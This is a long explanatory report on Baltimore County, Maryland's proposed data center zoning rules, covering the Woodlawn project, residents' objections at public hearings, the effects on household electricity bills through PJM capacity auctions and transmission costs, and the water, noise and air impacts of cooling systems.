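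Klareich's account of Maryland law may explain the caution. Klareich says court decisions have tied community benefits to land use, so counties can't really negotiate those benefits until they have settled zoning, siting and permits. By then, residents have lost much of their bargaining power. In one of the Frederick County dissents, Klareich argued for holding part of the discussion earlier, with residents taking part. The environmental agreements in the Baltimore County draft would instead be between the developer and the county.

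Developers would have to hold an additional public meeting before submitting a concept plan. In May, CCAN Action Fund quoted State Delegate Sheila Ruth making a similar request, that communities have a say early in planning. A meeting at that stage could lead a developer to change a building's position or cooling system before paying for detailed drawings, but it would not give residents a veto.

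The draft report proposed making data centers ineligible for the county's financial incentives. The rule would not affect state incentives.

### How the draft would change the 2024 law

| Subject | 2024 law | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Four manufacturing zones, R.C. 5 and some B.M. tracts | Primarily industrial areas; no agricultural land |
| Part of the county | East of Pulaski Highway or south of Liberty Road | Inside the URDL; fate of the road boundary unclear |
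| Distance from homes | Ordinary zone rules; 10 feet from lot lines in R.C. 5 | 750 feet |
| Schools, parks and day cares | No special distance | Data centers barred nearby; distance unclear |
| Approval | By right | No by-right approval; a judge's review in overburdened and underserved communities |
| Power and water | No special standards | Proof of utility capacity; minimal water use |
| Noise | A noise provision in the special standards | 55 decibels |
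| Environmental harm | No special agreement | Agreement with the county on reducing it |
| Community benefits | No special contract | County to explore requiring contracts |
| Public meetings | No extra meeting | One more before the concept plan |
| County incentives | No special exclusion | Ineligible |

### A ban, and the question of size

The council had allowed the board to recommend banning data centers altogether. The draft in effect rejected a ban by proposing setbacks and noise limits, which would be pointless if nobody could build. Neither The Banner nor WMAR-2 News reports whether the draft discussed a countywide ban and gave reasons for rejecting it. An explanation would have been useful to residents who wanted a ban, especially after Harford County had passed its own.

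It is also unclear whether the rules would treat a small data center differently from a hyperscale campus. WMAR-2 News calls the document a report on hyperscale data centers, while The Banner describes rules for data centers in general. Neither mentions a threshold in megawatts or square feet.

According to Nature Forward, the council's Bill 3-26 called for recommendations on how to define data centers and classify them for zoning. If the county kept the 2024 definition, which has no size threshold, a small site like Expedient's in Owings Mills could face the same setback as a 150-megawatt campus. A threshold would avoid that, but it would give developers a reason to design projects just below it or build in stages. The county would then need to count neighboring buildings under common ownership as one project.

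### The rules applied to Woodlawn

The Woodlawn site would pass the first location tests. It is in a built-up suburb with public water and sewer, so it is inside the URDL and is not farmland.

The Banner and Nature Forward do not give the site's zoning class in their accounts of the project. The site's former use does not establish the class, because offices can stand on land zoned for light manufacturing. If the site has that zoning, it would probably count as industrial. If it is in an office zone, which was not on the 2024 list either, the developer would have needed a zoning change even before the pause.

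The **distance from homes** is the test most likely to stop the project, and those accounts don't give the distance to the nearest home either. A square 42-acre site would be about 1,350 feet across. A 750-foot setback would leave about 19 acres for buildings if homes lined one edge, and no room if they lined two opposite edges. The real site is not a square, and streets or parking lots may separate it from its neighbors, but the example shows why a survey could decide the matter before a judge heard any evidence. The developer would also have to measure the distance to schools, parks and day cares.

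The evidence on community status is much better, since the census tract near the site meets both state definitions. According to Nature Forward, a tract counts as underserved if at least 25 percent of residents have low incomes, at least 50 percent are nonwhite, or at least 15 percent have limited English. Woodlawn as a whole is 77 to 79 percent nonwhite, and almost 20 percent of its residents have limited English.

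The state's 75th-percentile cutoff for the "overburdened" label applies to individual pollutants and hazards, so the tract can qualify even though its overall environmental justice score is 68.1 percent. Nature Forward is particularly concerned about fine particles, ozone and road traffic in the area.

If the county used the state's definitions, an administrative law judge would have to review the project. The developer would first have to hold the extra public meeting, and would at some point have to show that BGE and the water system could serve the site. Offering BGE five acres for a substation would not prove that the power was available.

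These duties would be difficult for Security Land to meet because it had no operator to choose the cooling system and generators. The draft would make it harder for the company to win approval first and find an operator later, as Nature Forward suspected it planned to do.

Under the draft, the Woodlawn project could still go ahead with a judge's approval if its zone qualified and the buildings could stand far enough from homes and other protected places.

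### Early reactions

At the July presentation, resident Reed Cahill welcomed what sounded like an attempt to slow an "inevitable tide of corporate interests and big tech." Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP told WMAR-2 News that the county needed more research and that data centers should go in "equitable spaces," not just in minority communities.

Tolson identified a weakness. A judge's review would give overburdened and underserved communities more protection once a developer had chosen them, but it would not direct the developer elsewhere. The siting rules might even make developers less likely to go elsewhere, because they would keep data centers out of the countryside and favor industrial land, much of which is in the same southeastern and southwestern areas that the 2024 law had opened. The 750-foot setback would help people living beside a proposed site, whatever their race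 or income, but would not spread data centers more evenly around the county.

Council members talked mostly about timing. David Marks told The Banner that "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it" and proposed extending the pause by six months. Council chair Mike Ertel supported an extension, while Pat Young wanted to see the board's final recommendations first. Julian Jones, the Democratic nominee for county executive, declined to comment.

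The Maryland Tech Council at first avoided the details, and a spokesperson promised to keep working with policymakers. Shortly before the September hearing, its president, Kelly Schulz, objected to the longer pause that Marks and others were by then seeking. She told WMAR-2 News that it was premature because the County Council did not yet have the report. The County Council had not formally received the report because the board had not voted on it, but the draft had been public for weeks.

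Candidates for the new council wanted to go further than Marks had in July. Seven of the nine Democratic nominees issued a joint statement supporting a one-year extension, the length the council eventually chose. One of them, Shawn McIntosh, who was running in a northern district, rejected the draft's basic approach and called for a ban.

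## What did residents object to?

The crowd at the September 3 hearing in Towson opposed large data centers in Baltimore County, even though the draft before the Planning Board was far stricter than the 2024 law. Few details of that night's testimony are available, but residents' reasons are easier to find in accounts of the board's May 21 meeting.

### The September 3 hearing

Baltimore Fishbowl reported about three dozen protesters outside the board's office before the hearing and an overflow crowd during it, but gave no total turnout. The Banner called the board's hearing room small and reported that about 50 people filled it in July. If the board used the same room in September, 60 or 70 people could have been enough for an overflow.

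Baltimore Fishbowl's short account does not give the number of speakers, their names or the changes they wanted in the draft. It also mentions no supporters of data centers, but this is weak evidence that none came, since a few had spoken in May. The board usually posts minutes and a recording of its hearings on the Baltimore County Government website, and those would be the fullest record of who testified.

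The news accounts differ slightly on what the crowd opposed. Baltimore Fishbowl describes people who did not want large data centers in the county, while CBS News describes people who did not want data centers in their own communities. The county could address the objection to size by banning data centers above a certain number of megawatts, which would not affect small sites like the one in Owings Mills. It could address the objection to location by requiring longer setbacks or changing where data centers are allowed. Only a countywide ban would satisfy any residents who wanted no data centers anywhere.

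Even someone who wanted to ban data centers had a reason to prefer the draft to no new rules, because the looser 2024 law would apply again after the pause if the council rejected the draft and passed nothing else. That position is hard to explain in the two minutes the board usually gives each speaker.

### The May 21 meeting

The board scheduled the May session for 5 to 7:30 p.m., after a rally at 4:15, according to Hoodline's *Towson Turns Up Heat as Baltimore County Puts Data Centers on Trial* (2026). More than 50 people spoke, and the session had time for at most 75 at two minutes each.

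The hearing was the region's third public hearing on data centers that week, after others in Howard and Harford counties, CBS News reported. Demonstrators stood in the rain beforehand. CCAN Action Fund says they included clergy, students and environmental advocates, some from the Sierra Club's Greater Baltimore Group and Interfaith Power & Light, a network of congregations that works on climate change.

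Most of the opponents named in accounts of the meeting belonged to these groups. Joshua Long, whom both CCAN Action Fund and WMAR-2 News quoted, is an organizer with Interfaith Power & Light. He also lives in Woodlawn, so he had a personal stake in the proposal there, but the quotations as a whole probably overrepresent people with experience talking to reporters.

The supporters accepted limits on developers. One wanted "sensible, taxpayer-focused rules" that would give the county the benefits and leave the costs with the industry. Another thought the county should at least get the benefits if it was "destined to suffer the cost." This second argument is strongest for costs that cross county lines. A data center in Virginia can affect electricity prices in Maryland, but its noise won't reach Woodlawn. Residents could still avoid the noise and exhaust of a local data center by refusing to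 have one.

A third speaker said data centers would "absolutely help our local economy" but asked whether that benefit would be worth the new problems. Proof of higher tax revenue would not have answered this resident's question.

### The main complaints

**Electricity.** Long feared that demand from a 150-megawatt data center would make the family's energy bills "even worse." Dustin Branch of CCAN Action Fund said working families already faced skyrocketing utility bills. People anywhere in the county could share this concern, because customers who live miles from a data center still help pay for the power system.

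Marie LaPorte of the Sierra Club group feared that data centers would slow the move away from electricity made with fossil fuels. Protecting households from higher bills would not address this concern.

Speakers worried about how much water data centers use and how they might pollute it. LaPorte raised both concerns, while Long feared chemicals in local waterways. Branch spoke of flooding and of the county's rivers, which flow into the Chesapeake Bay. A cooling system that reuses its water would help reduce water use, but the county would still need to know what the site discharged.

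One speaker in May described systems "designed to reduce demand on freshwater resources" and said they still had to meet environmental standards. That sounds like a partial defense of the industry, though CBS News did not identify the speaker or the systems.

**Noise, air and heat.** Long said noise and "heat island effects" would leave fewer safe places for children to play outdoors. A heat island is a built-up area that stays warmer than its surroundings, partly because roofs and pavement absorb the sun's heat. The Woodlawn site already has a large office complex, so a data center there would add heat mainly through its computers and cooling equipment. LaPorte was concerned about how air and noise pollution would affect residents and wildlife.

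Residents objected to secrecy and late notice. State Delegate Sheila Ruth thanked the county for slowing a "data center gold rush" long enough to allow public input, and asked that communities have a say early in the planning of any project. Woodlawn residents had good reason to want that, because no one from Security Land was at their December meeting to answer questions.

WMAR-2 News also reported in May that some of the remaining meetings on the study would be closed to the public. The county describes all Planning Board meetings as open, so the closed ones were probably sessions of the staff working group. The complaint about notice is weaker for the draft, which was online seven weeks before the September hearing. David Marks told WMAR-2 News that the board's work was "very comprehensive," but he still wanted more time for comment.

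**Distrust of AI companies.** Long objected to the "forced inevitability of AI" and wanted the public to have a bigger say in how people introduce the technology. Long did not oppose AI as a whole, and neither did a speaker at the May rally, who said, "I am not anti-AI, anti-tech." Both rejected the idea that a community had to accept a data center because the technology was coming anyway. The council's pause was fairly good evidence for their view, since it had stopped the Woodlawn project from starting that summer.

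Others focused more on money. Many speakers in May asked the board to value people over profit. The May rally's slogan was "Communities First, Not Big Tech," although no big technology company had publicly joined the Woodlawn project. In July, council candidate Shawn McIntosh said growth should not come at residents' expense to benefit "Billionaires" who live elsewhere.

### A ban or strict rules

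People who wanted a ban could point to neighboring Harford County, which many speakers praised in May while it was considering one. Harford officials had first proposed a temporary pause for study, but County Executive Bob Cassilly decided data centers were "not appropriate for Harford County" and asked for a ban instead. The Harford council passed it unanimously in June after dozens of residents spoke in support, according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*.

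The May board meeting can't show what the county's electorate wanted, although one speaker told the board that "the electorate is speaking tonight" and did not want data centers in the county. Baltimore County has more than 800,000 residents, and about 50 or 60 spoke, including some supporters. The candidates' positions are better evidence of what voters wanted, because candidates had a strong incentive to find out. Most of the Democratic council nominees had backed a longer pause, but The Banner reported only McIntosh as calling for a ban.

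Other residents wanted strict rules. The draft that came out in July met some of their requests.

| Request in May | July draft, as The Banner and WMAR-2 News describe it |
|---|---|
| Allow data centers only in industrial areas | Primarily industrial areas |
| Give communities a say early in planning | One more public meeting before the concept plan |
| Keep costs with the industry | No county incentives; county to explore contracts for community benefits |
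| Make water and electricity use public | No requirement mentioned |
| Have a plan to get all energy from new renewable sources | No requirement mentioned |

Publishing each data center's water and electricity use would be the cheaper of the two requests missing from the draft, because operators have to track both to pay their bills. It would also make other rules easier to enforce. For example, the draft would require developers to minimize water use, but neighbors could hardly tell whether a company had done so without the figures. Companies might object that the figures would reveal business information to competitors, a problem the county could reduce by publishing annual totals instead of daily ones.

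The request for new renewable energy was much more demanding. The word "new" matters because a data center that buys power from an existing solar farm may leave other customers to use more power from gas or coal. New supply would avoid that. Solar panels in Maryland produce, very roughly, a sixth of their maximum output averaged over a year, so matching a 150-megawatt data center running around the clock would take about 900 megawatts of panels.

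Even then, the panels would produce nothing at night. The county would have to decide whether a developer's solar power had to match its electricity use every hour, which would also require batteries or other sources, or only in total over a year. The May speakers asked only that developers have a plan for all this. Writing a plan is easier than supplying the power, so the rule would accomplish little unless the county could penalize a company that didn't follow its plan.

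### The fairness objection

Many complaints about the Woodlawn proposal were mainly about who would live beside it. Long described the area to WMAR-2 News as "a Black community, minority community, lower class, middle class folks" and told CCAN Action Fund that many immigrant families lived there too. Nature Forward's figures on race and language largely support this description.

Maryland can give a census tract the "underserved" label because of race or language alone, so the label does not show that the people living near the site are poor.

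Long said it was "obvious they're putting them in areas where there could be more pollution." Long was making a claim about motive as well as result, and the two need different evidence. Security Land already owned the vacant office complex, which is enough to explain why it wanted to build there. It did not search the county for a minority neighborhood. The county also had no large data centers yet, so there was no pattern of existing sites to cite as evidence.

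The council's role is harder to defend because members never publicly explained the 2024 boundary along Liberty Road. Long's suspicion is therefore more plausible about the zoning map than about the landowner's decision.

The fairness objection could hold even if the developer had chosen the site for ordinary business reasons. The tract near the site already meets the state's definition of an overburdened community, and backup generators would add to the pollution there. It could be unfair for the whole county to share the tax revenue from a data center while people living nearby got the noise and exhaust.

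Branch also raised property values, saying that homes in Black communities like Woodlawn are worth 21 to 23 percent less than comparable homes elsewhere. Those figures probably come from national research on majority-Black neighborhoods, not from a study of Woodlawn. The gap existed before the proposal, so it isn't evidence that a data center would lower prices, but it may help explain why homeowners there might be especially worried about a further loss. Branch pointed to Historic East Towson, a Black neighborhood that development had repeatedly split up, as a warning about how long the damage from such decisions can last.

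To address the fairness objection, the draft would have an administrative law judge review projects case by case. This would slow projects in places like Woodlawn and might stop some, but a developer could still build there after persuading the judge. Residents who opposed a project might have to pay for a lawyer and expert witnesses, which could be difficult for a community the county had labeled underserved. The judge would also review each project separately, so several acceptable data centers could together create a heavy burden unless the judge had to count the pollution already there.

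To avoid delay, a company might prefer a site where it would not have to go before the judge, especially if it had not yet bought land. But Security Land already owned its site and would have more reason to go through the review than to leave. The 750-foot setback is probably a bigger obstacle to its project.

One speaker in May asked for data centers to be kept in industrial areas. That would not fix the unfairness either, because so much of the industrial land is in the southeast and southwest. Opening industrial land north of Liberty Road would spread the sites more widely, but people living nearby might object just as strongly.

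The county could instead bar data centers from overburdened and underserved communities. If it used the state's definitions, the rule would keep data centers out of Woodlawn without a hearing. The rule could also exclude so much industrial land that few large sites remained, which would please residents who wanted a ban but disappoint those who hoped for tax revenue.

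## Would data centers raise household electricity bills?

Data centers have already raised electricity bills in Baltimore County, although the county has no large ones. Most of the extra cost comes from data centers elsewhere in the region, so keeping new ones out of the county would spare residents only part of it.

### What a BGE bill pays for

A household's BGE bill has two main parts, plus taxes and surcharges. The supply charge pays for the electricity and for the high-voltage lines that carry it across the region. The delivery charge pays for BGE's local wires, poles and substations. BGE buys power for most of its households on a wholesale market run by PJM, which operates the power grid in Maryland and all or part of 12 other states. Households that choose another supplier depend on the same market.

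Data centers can raise household bills in two main ways. They add to the demand that power plants must be ready to meet, which raises the price of keeping those plants available. They also need new transmission lines and substations, and utilities spread much of that cost across all their customers. Higher demand can also raise the price of the electricity itself, but that effect is harder to measure.

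### The price of having power plants ready

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to be available when demand peaks, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. This availability is called capacity and is priced in dollars per megawatt per day. When PJM expects demand to grow faster than supply, the price rises for everyone, including households whose use has not changed.

On July 14, 2026, PJM (2026) announced that the price in its latest capacity auction, for the year starting in June 2028, was $325 per megawatt per day, the most that federal regulators allow. That is about 11 times the regional price of $28.92 for the year that ended in May 2025, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). For a household that draws 3 kilowatts when regional demand peaks, capacity would cost about $30 a month at the new price, compared with less than $3 at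 the older one.

The best estimate of the data centers' share comes from Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38.2 percent. For the last four auctions combined, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46.2 percent of the cost.

Those sums include data centers that haven't been built yet. The demand forecast for the July auction included 21,470 megawatts of data center load, up from 7,927 in the forecast for the 2025–26 auction. If developers drop some of those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

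Data centers raised the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026 from $103.40 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour, an increase of nearly 11 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics. A Maryland household uses very roughly 11 megawatt-hours a year, so if its supplier passed on the average increase, it would pay about $120 more a year, or $10 a month. Monitoring Analytics' estimate counts only capacity costs and leaves out any effect of data centers on the price of electricity or transmission, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026).

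The price cap is holding the cost down for now. The Maryland Energy Administration credits it with saving customers across the region $13.3 billion in the July auction. PJM agreed to cap prices for four auctions. July's was the third, and PJM scheduled the fourth for December 2026. Unless PJM and federal regulators extend the cap, data centers could add much more to bills after that.

A cap can't add power plants, either. In July PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less capacity than its reliability standard requires. This shortfall would leave PJM with smaller reserves on the worst days, though it doesn't make blackouts certain.

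### What else has raised bills

The first big jump in capacity prices, for the year starting in June 2025, had more than one cause. The monitor estimated in one scenario that data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the roughly $12.5 billion increase, according to *Customers to see higher electric bills this fall* by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, an independent state agency that represents residential utility customers. The office also blamed PJM for leaving two Anne Arundel County power plants, Brandon Shores and H.A. Wagner, out of the auction. The Baltimore Banner reported that this decision added $5 billion.

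The two estimates add up to more than the whole increase. Both could still be right, because each describes what would have happened if one thing had been different. In a tight market, either less demand or more supply could have lowered the price sharply, so the two estimates can include part of the same increase.

Supply also matters over a longer period. In *Energy supply shortfall, data center growth drive Maryland utility cost discussion* (Ceryanek, December 2026), a utility executive blamed higher prices on the region's shrinking power supply. PJM's records partly support this. The supply available to the region fell from about 214,000 megawatts for 2021–22 to 196,000 for 2025–26, then rose to 202,000 for 2028–29.

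Capacity also accounts for only about a third of the latest rise in wholesale costs. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the total rose $38 per megawatt-hour, and $23 of that was for the electricity itself. January 2026 was by far the most expensive month, probably because of cold weather.

The delivery part of the bill has been rising for separate reasons. Borgula reports in Baltimore Fishbowl that, according to the People's Counsel, some delivery costs have more than doubled since 2012, and certain programs let utilities recover their spending faster. A resident who compares an old BGE bill with a new one sees the combined effect of all these causes.

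County staff concluded in the July draft report that data centers had raised energy bills and would keep doing so for at least three more years, WMAR-2 News reported. PJM's auctions support that conclusion. They have already set capacity prices through May 2029, nearly three years after the draft came out, and the County Council cannot change them.

### Who pays for the lines

PJM also decides how to divide the cost of major new transmission lines among its utilities, which pass their shares on to customers. For lines of 500 kilovolts or more, it assigns half the cost by each area's share of regional demand and half by a forecast of where the line's power will go, according to the American Public Power Association.

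On May 7, 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel filed a complaint about these rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees PJM. The office calculated that PJM had assigned Maryland customers $2 billion of the $22 billion cost of projects it had advanced over three years, mainly to serve data centers. Maryland customers would pay $1.6 billion of that over the next ten years. An average residential customer would pay about $345 over that period, or just under $3 a month.

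These estimates come from one side in a legal dispute. PJM's rules are based on the idea that everyone connected to a stronger grid benefits from it, and the two sides disagree about how much. In its complaint, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) asked FERC to find the rules unjust and to make any refunds effective from the filing date. Eighty state lawmakers backed the complaint, arguing that Maryland suffers more than other states because it is next to Virginia's data centers, according to Utility Dive.

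Even if the People's Counsel is right about every dollar, the new lines add much less to a typical bill than capacity does.

### How much power 150 megawatts is

The 150-megawatt Woodlawn project would use 1,314,000 megawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power all year. At 11 megawatt-hours per household, that would supply about 120,000 Maryland households, equal to more than a third of the households in Baltimore County. The Banner's ratio gives only 60,000, but that ratio was a minimum and implies that each household uses about 22 megawatt-hours a year.

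No data center runs at its maximum all year. A data center's *load factor* is its average electricity use as a share of its peak use. Maryland law has used load factors of 80 and 60 percent to define very large customers.

| Average load | Electricity per year | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,314,000 MWh | About 120,000 |
| 80 percent | 1,051,200 MWh | About 96,000 |
| 60 percent | 788,400 MWh | About 72,000 |

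Even the lowest figure is a lot of electricity for one address. But the data center would pay for the power it used, so household bills would not necessarily rise by a similar proportion. Other customers would pay more only if its demand raised their electricity prices, or if it did not cover the cost of the equipment built for it.

### What a county ban could prevent

A ban would do almost nothing about regional capacity prices. The Woodlawn project would add 0.7 percent to the data center demand in PJM's latest forecast. If the $6.3 billion were split equally among the megawatts of that demand, the project's share would be about $44 million a year, or less than a dollar for each of the 67 million people PJM serves. The project would not have raised the price in the July auction, because the price was already at the cap, but it would have made the shortage slightly worse.

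The saving could also disappear if a company turned away from Woodlawn built in Virginia or Pennsylvania instead, where it would probably buy capacity in the same auctions. Baltimore County households would then pay nearly the same capacity price as if the county had approved the data center.

Local costs are a better argument for a ban. An advocate quoted in News From The States' *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* warned that rates would go up if officials approved a very large data center that needed new transmission and distribution lines and a substation. That risk is real if other customers have to share the cost, but smaller if the developer pays for everything. A large customer that paid more than it cost to connect could lower delivery charges for its neighbors.

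BGE's territory can also have a higher capacity price than the rest of the region when it has too few power plants and the lines can't bring in enough power from outside. For the year starting in June 2025, the price there was $466.35, according to Inside Climate News' *Consumer Watchdog Accuses Regional Grid Operator of Overcharging Marylanders for Power*, while the regional price was $269.92. The two prices have matched in the three auctions since. A cluster of large data centers in the county would make another gap more likely, and BGE customers would pay the extra cost without sharing it with people in Ohio or Illinois.

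The location of data centers could also affect bills through PJM's plan for a special "backstop" purchase to make up the July shortfall. In August comments, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) estimated that over 15 years the plan could cost residential customers up to $79.6 million at BGE and up to $483.2 million at Potomac Edison, the utility in western Maryland. PJM based the shares on projected data center growth, and Potomac Edison's territory includes the hyperscale cluster in Frederick County. Under such a formula, a county that keeps data centers out could save its residents money, provided BGE's forecasts reflect the ban.

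| Cost | Size | Could a county ban avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional capacity prices | About $10 a month per household | Hardly any of it |
| New regional transmission lines | Just under $3 a month per household | Very little |
| PJM's backstop purchase | Up to $79.6 million for BGE households over 15 years | Some, if forecasts fall |
| A higher capacity price in BGE's area | None in the last three auctions | It would lower the risk |
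| Lines and substations for a site in the county | Depends on the project | Yes, but a developer could also be made to pay |

A supporter told the Planning Board in May that the county should get the benefits if it was "destined to suffer the cost." That argument is therefore mostly right about the two regional costs at the top of the table. Planners in Charles County, in southern Maryland, made a similar argument in February, warning that delay could send developers to neighboring counties, which would get the economic benefits while Charles County still felt the regional effects, according to The BayNet's *Planning Commission Delays Action On Data Center Zoning In Charles County* (2026).

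The argument is weaker if every county follows it. If every county in the region approved data centers because its neighbors would do so anyway, demand would grow faster and households in all of them would pay more for electricity. Dawud Abdur-Rahman, a member of the Charles County commission, called it "almost not fair" that counties had to compete over data centers.

### What the Utility RELIEF Act changes

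Maryland has tried to make data centers pay more of the costs they impose on the grid. A 2025 law, the Next Generation Energy Act, created a separate tariff, or set of rates, to recover such costs from very large electricity users, according to CCAN Action Fund's *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*. The Utility RELIEF Act, which Governor Moore signed in May 2026, extended the tariff to more users.

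The 2025 law covered customers with a demand of at least 100 megawatts and a load factor of 80 percent. The new act lowered those thresholds to 25 megawatts and 60 percent, according to the Maryland Tech Council (2026). The lower load factor threshold matters for a project like Woodlawn's because the original tariff would not have applied to a 150-megawatt data center with a load factor of 70 percent, but the new definition covers it.

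Some lawmakers wanted to go further and cover every data center, regardless of size, through House Bill 1082, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Large Load Customers* (2026). Kumar Barve, who chairs the Maryland Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, cautioned legislators that existing data centers might pay twice if they had already paid for their grid connections.

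Moore claimed that under the act "data centers will pay for the grid upgrades that they need," according to SBYBIZ's *Battles Over Data Centers Intensify in the State House*. That could be true of a substation in Woodlawn, but the extent depends on details such as whether a developer must keep paying for equipment if its data center opens late or never fills up. That is a fair worry about a project with no operator. The commission had not finished its rules for the tariff when Barve wrote to legislators during the 2026 session. Utilities such as BGE faced a September 1 deadline for their new rates, two days before the Towson hearing.

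The act can do little about the larger regional costs. Maryland regulators can't charge data centers in other states, as the state's members of Congress noted in a letter to FERC (97.7 The Bay, *Maryland Democrats Urge FERC to Protect Marylanders from Rising Electricity Costs*). A tariff would make a Maryland data center pay for its own capacity, but households would still pay the higher capacity price that its demand had helped to cause.

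Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to fix this by buying capacity for data centers in an auction separate from the regular one. Data centers would then bid against each other for scarce supply, and households would not have to match their price. That would protect Baltimore County residents from costs caused by data centers in Virginia as well as Maryland, which neither the council nor the state legislature can do alone.

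The act encourages data centers to provide their own new clean energy. A project that added as much dependable power as it used would do little to raise capacity prices. Solar panels alone would not be enough, because the grid can be under the most strain after dark.

### The state study

In addition to the Planning Board's study, the Maryland General Assembly's law *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) required a statewide study of data centers' environmental, energy and economic effects. Moore vetoed that study, and lawmakers revived it in December 2025.

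The law divided the work among the Maryland Department of the Environment, the Maryland Energy Administration and the University of Maryland's business school. The Department of Legislative Services, the legislature's research staff, was to coordinate it. The final report was due on September 1, 2026, the same day as the utilities' deadline.

It is unclear whether the agencies met that date, and no published version was easy to find by early December, so the study's electricity findings can't yet be compared with the monitor's estimates. The study would be most useful if it included a forecast for each utility's territory, since the regional figures don't show BGE customers how much a data center in their own county would cost them.

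## What is known about water, noise and air pollution?

Noise and exhaust from data centers mainly affect the people nearby, while the cost of powering the centers is spread across the region. Distance alone probably wouldn't protect those people from generator noise, because 750 feet isn't enough to reduce 105 decibels to the draft's limit of 55. One data center is unlikely to cause a water shortage in the Baltimore region, although one as large as the Woodlawn proposal could use a great deal of water. The evidence on air pollution is the weakest, since most of it comes from permits and estimates rather than monitors near working data centers.

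### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat much as sweat cools skin. Water picks up heat from the building, then some of the water evaporates in a cooling tower, and the operator replaces the water lost. A closed-loop system pumps the same fluid repeatedly between the servers and a chiller, a machine that removes heat from the fluid.

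Faith Klareich, who advised the county's working group, told thejoyofptap that closed-loop cooling systems had perhaps 10 percent of the market. Most centers still used open-loop systems, which lose water to evaporation, or air cooling. Amazon has told Frederick County that at least one of its buildings there will be air-cooled.

A cooling system described as "closed loop" can still consume water, because its chiller has to release heat outdoors, either with fans or by evaporating water in a tower. A county that wanted to limit water use would need to ask the developer which method the site would use.

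Evaporating one gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 150-megawatt data center at full power gives off 3.6 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing all of it by evaporation would take about 1.4 million gallons of water a day. A single-family home in Baltimore County uses about 82 gallons a day, according to the county study that The Banner cites.

Klareich's estimates imply that if a center of Woodlawn's size used a closed loop instead, it would save as much water as roughly 13,000 to 15,000 homes use, but need as much extra electricity as 12,000 to 18,000 homes. That trade isn't clearly worthwhile in a region that is short of power plants and, in most years, has plenty of water.

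### How much is 500,000 gallons?

WMAR-2 News reported in July, in its story on the draft, that a data center could use more than 500,000 gallons of water. The station did not specify the center's size or the time period, but it almost certainly meant a hyperscale center and a single day. The interviewer at thejoyofptap recalled Loudoun Water, the utility in Loudoun County, Virginia, citing about half a million gallons a day for hyperscale centers, and much of the working group's material came from Loudoun. A yearly figure is unlikely because 500,000 gallons is only as much as 17 homes use in a year.

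The county study also includes a much lower figure, which The Banner reports as about 18,000 gallons a day for a data center in Northern Virginia, as much as 220 homes use. The larger figure would equal the use of about 6,100 homes.

Loudoun's total suggests that the lower number is closer to typical. Data centers there used about 900 million gallons in 2023, or about 2.5 million gallons a day, according to *Dateline Ashburn*, an article in the telecommunications trade publication Broadband Breakfast. Five centers using 500,000 gallons a day each would have used that much. Loudoun now has more than 250 centers. If all of them had been open in 2023, they would have used an average of about 10,000 gallons a day each.

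But an average from Loudoun may be a poor guide to Woodlawn because it includes many smaller and older buildings. New hyperscale centers run from roughly 100 to 1,000 megawatts, according to *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, a paper that calls for standard water reporting from each facility. Evaporating 18,000 gallons a day would remove the heat from less than 2 megawatts of computing. A 150-megawatt center could use that little water only if it relied almost entirely on cooling that doesn't evaporate water.

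| Water use | Gallons a day | County homes using the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia center in the county study | 18,000 | About 220 |
| WMAR-2 News' figure, if daily | 500,000 | About 6,100 |
| 150 megawatts, cooled only by evaporation | About 1.4 million | About 17,000 |

Baltimore city's public water system also supplies most of the county's suburbs. It delivers roughly 200 million gallons a day to about 1.8 million people, and its plants can treat more. A center using 500,000 gallons a day would increase deliveries by 0.25 percent, and even the all-evaporative center would increase them by only 0.7 percent.

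Smaller water systems have less spare capacity. A request for 6 million gallons a day for a proposed data center in Newton County, Georgia, could have used up the county's spare supply, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems. A representative of the local water authority said, "we just don't have the water." The same amount is about 3 percent of what the Baltimore system delivers.

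The paper's main concern is peak demand. Evaporative cooling systems need the most water in hot weather, when people are also watering lawns, and a utility has to size its pipes and pumps for those days. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin's *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* found a similar gap between average and peak use, with data centers upstream of the Washington area consuming less than 0.1 million gallons a day on average but about 0.3 million at peak. The commission considers their current effect modest. However, Baltimore's reservoirs are on other rivers, and neither figure shows whether the mains under Woodlawn could carry the extra water at peak demand.

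The 10,000 employees who once worked at the site's old office complex would have used about 150,000 gallons of water on a workday, based on a common planning figure of 15 gallons per worker. A data center using 18,000 gallons a day would draw much less from the water system than the offices did, while one using 500,000 would draw more than three times as much.

The Maryland Tech Council and other data center supporters say some golf courses use nearly as much water as a data center, The Banner reports. This is plausible, since an inch of water over one acre is about 27,000 gallons, and a course that puts an inch a week on 80 acres uses about 310,000 gallons a day. But golf courses water mostly in the warmer months, and many draw from ponds or wells instead of the drinking water supply.

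Supporters also say cooling systems are improving and some can run on recycled wastewater. Loudoun Water says its water reuse system and its storage in old quarries have kept it ahead of growth in housing and data centers. Woodlawn would need new pipes to use recycled wastewater. Sparrows Point has a better precedent than Woodlawn, since the steel mill there used treated wastewater from the city's Back River plant for decades.

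Supplying data centers with water is harder in a drought. Loudoun imposed mandatory water restrictions in 2024, and the Fairfax County Environmental Quality Advisory Council (2024), also in Northern Virginia, warned that evaporative cooling could put too much stress on the region's supply in a drought. It wanted Fairfax to accept such cooling only under certain conditions, one of which was that the utility could interrupt the supply. A data center has to keep cooling its servers during an interruption, so the operator would need stored water or a second cooling system.

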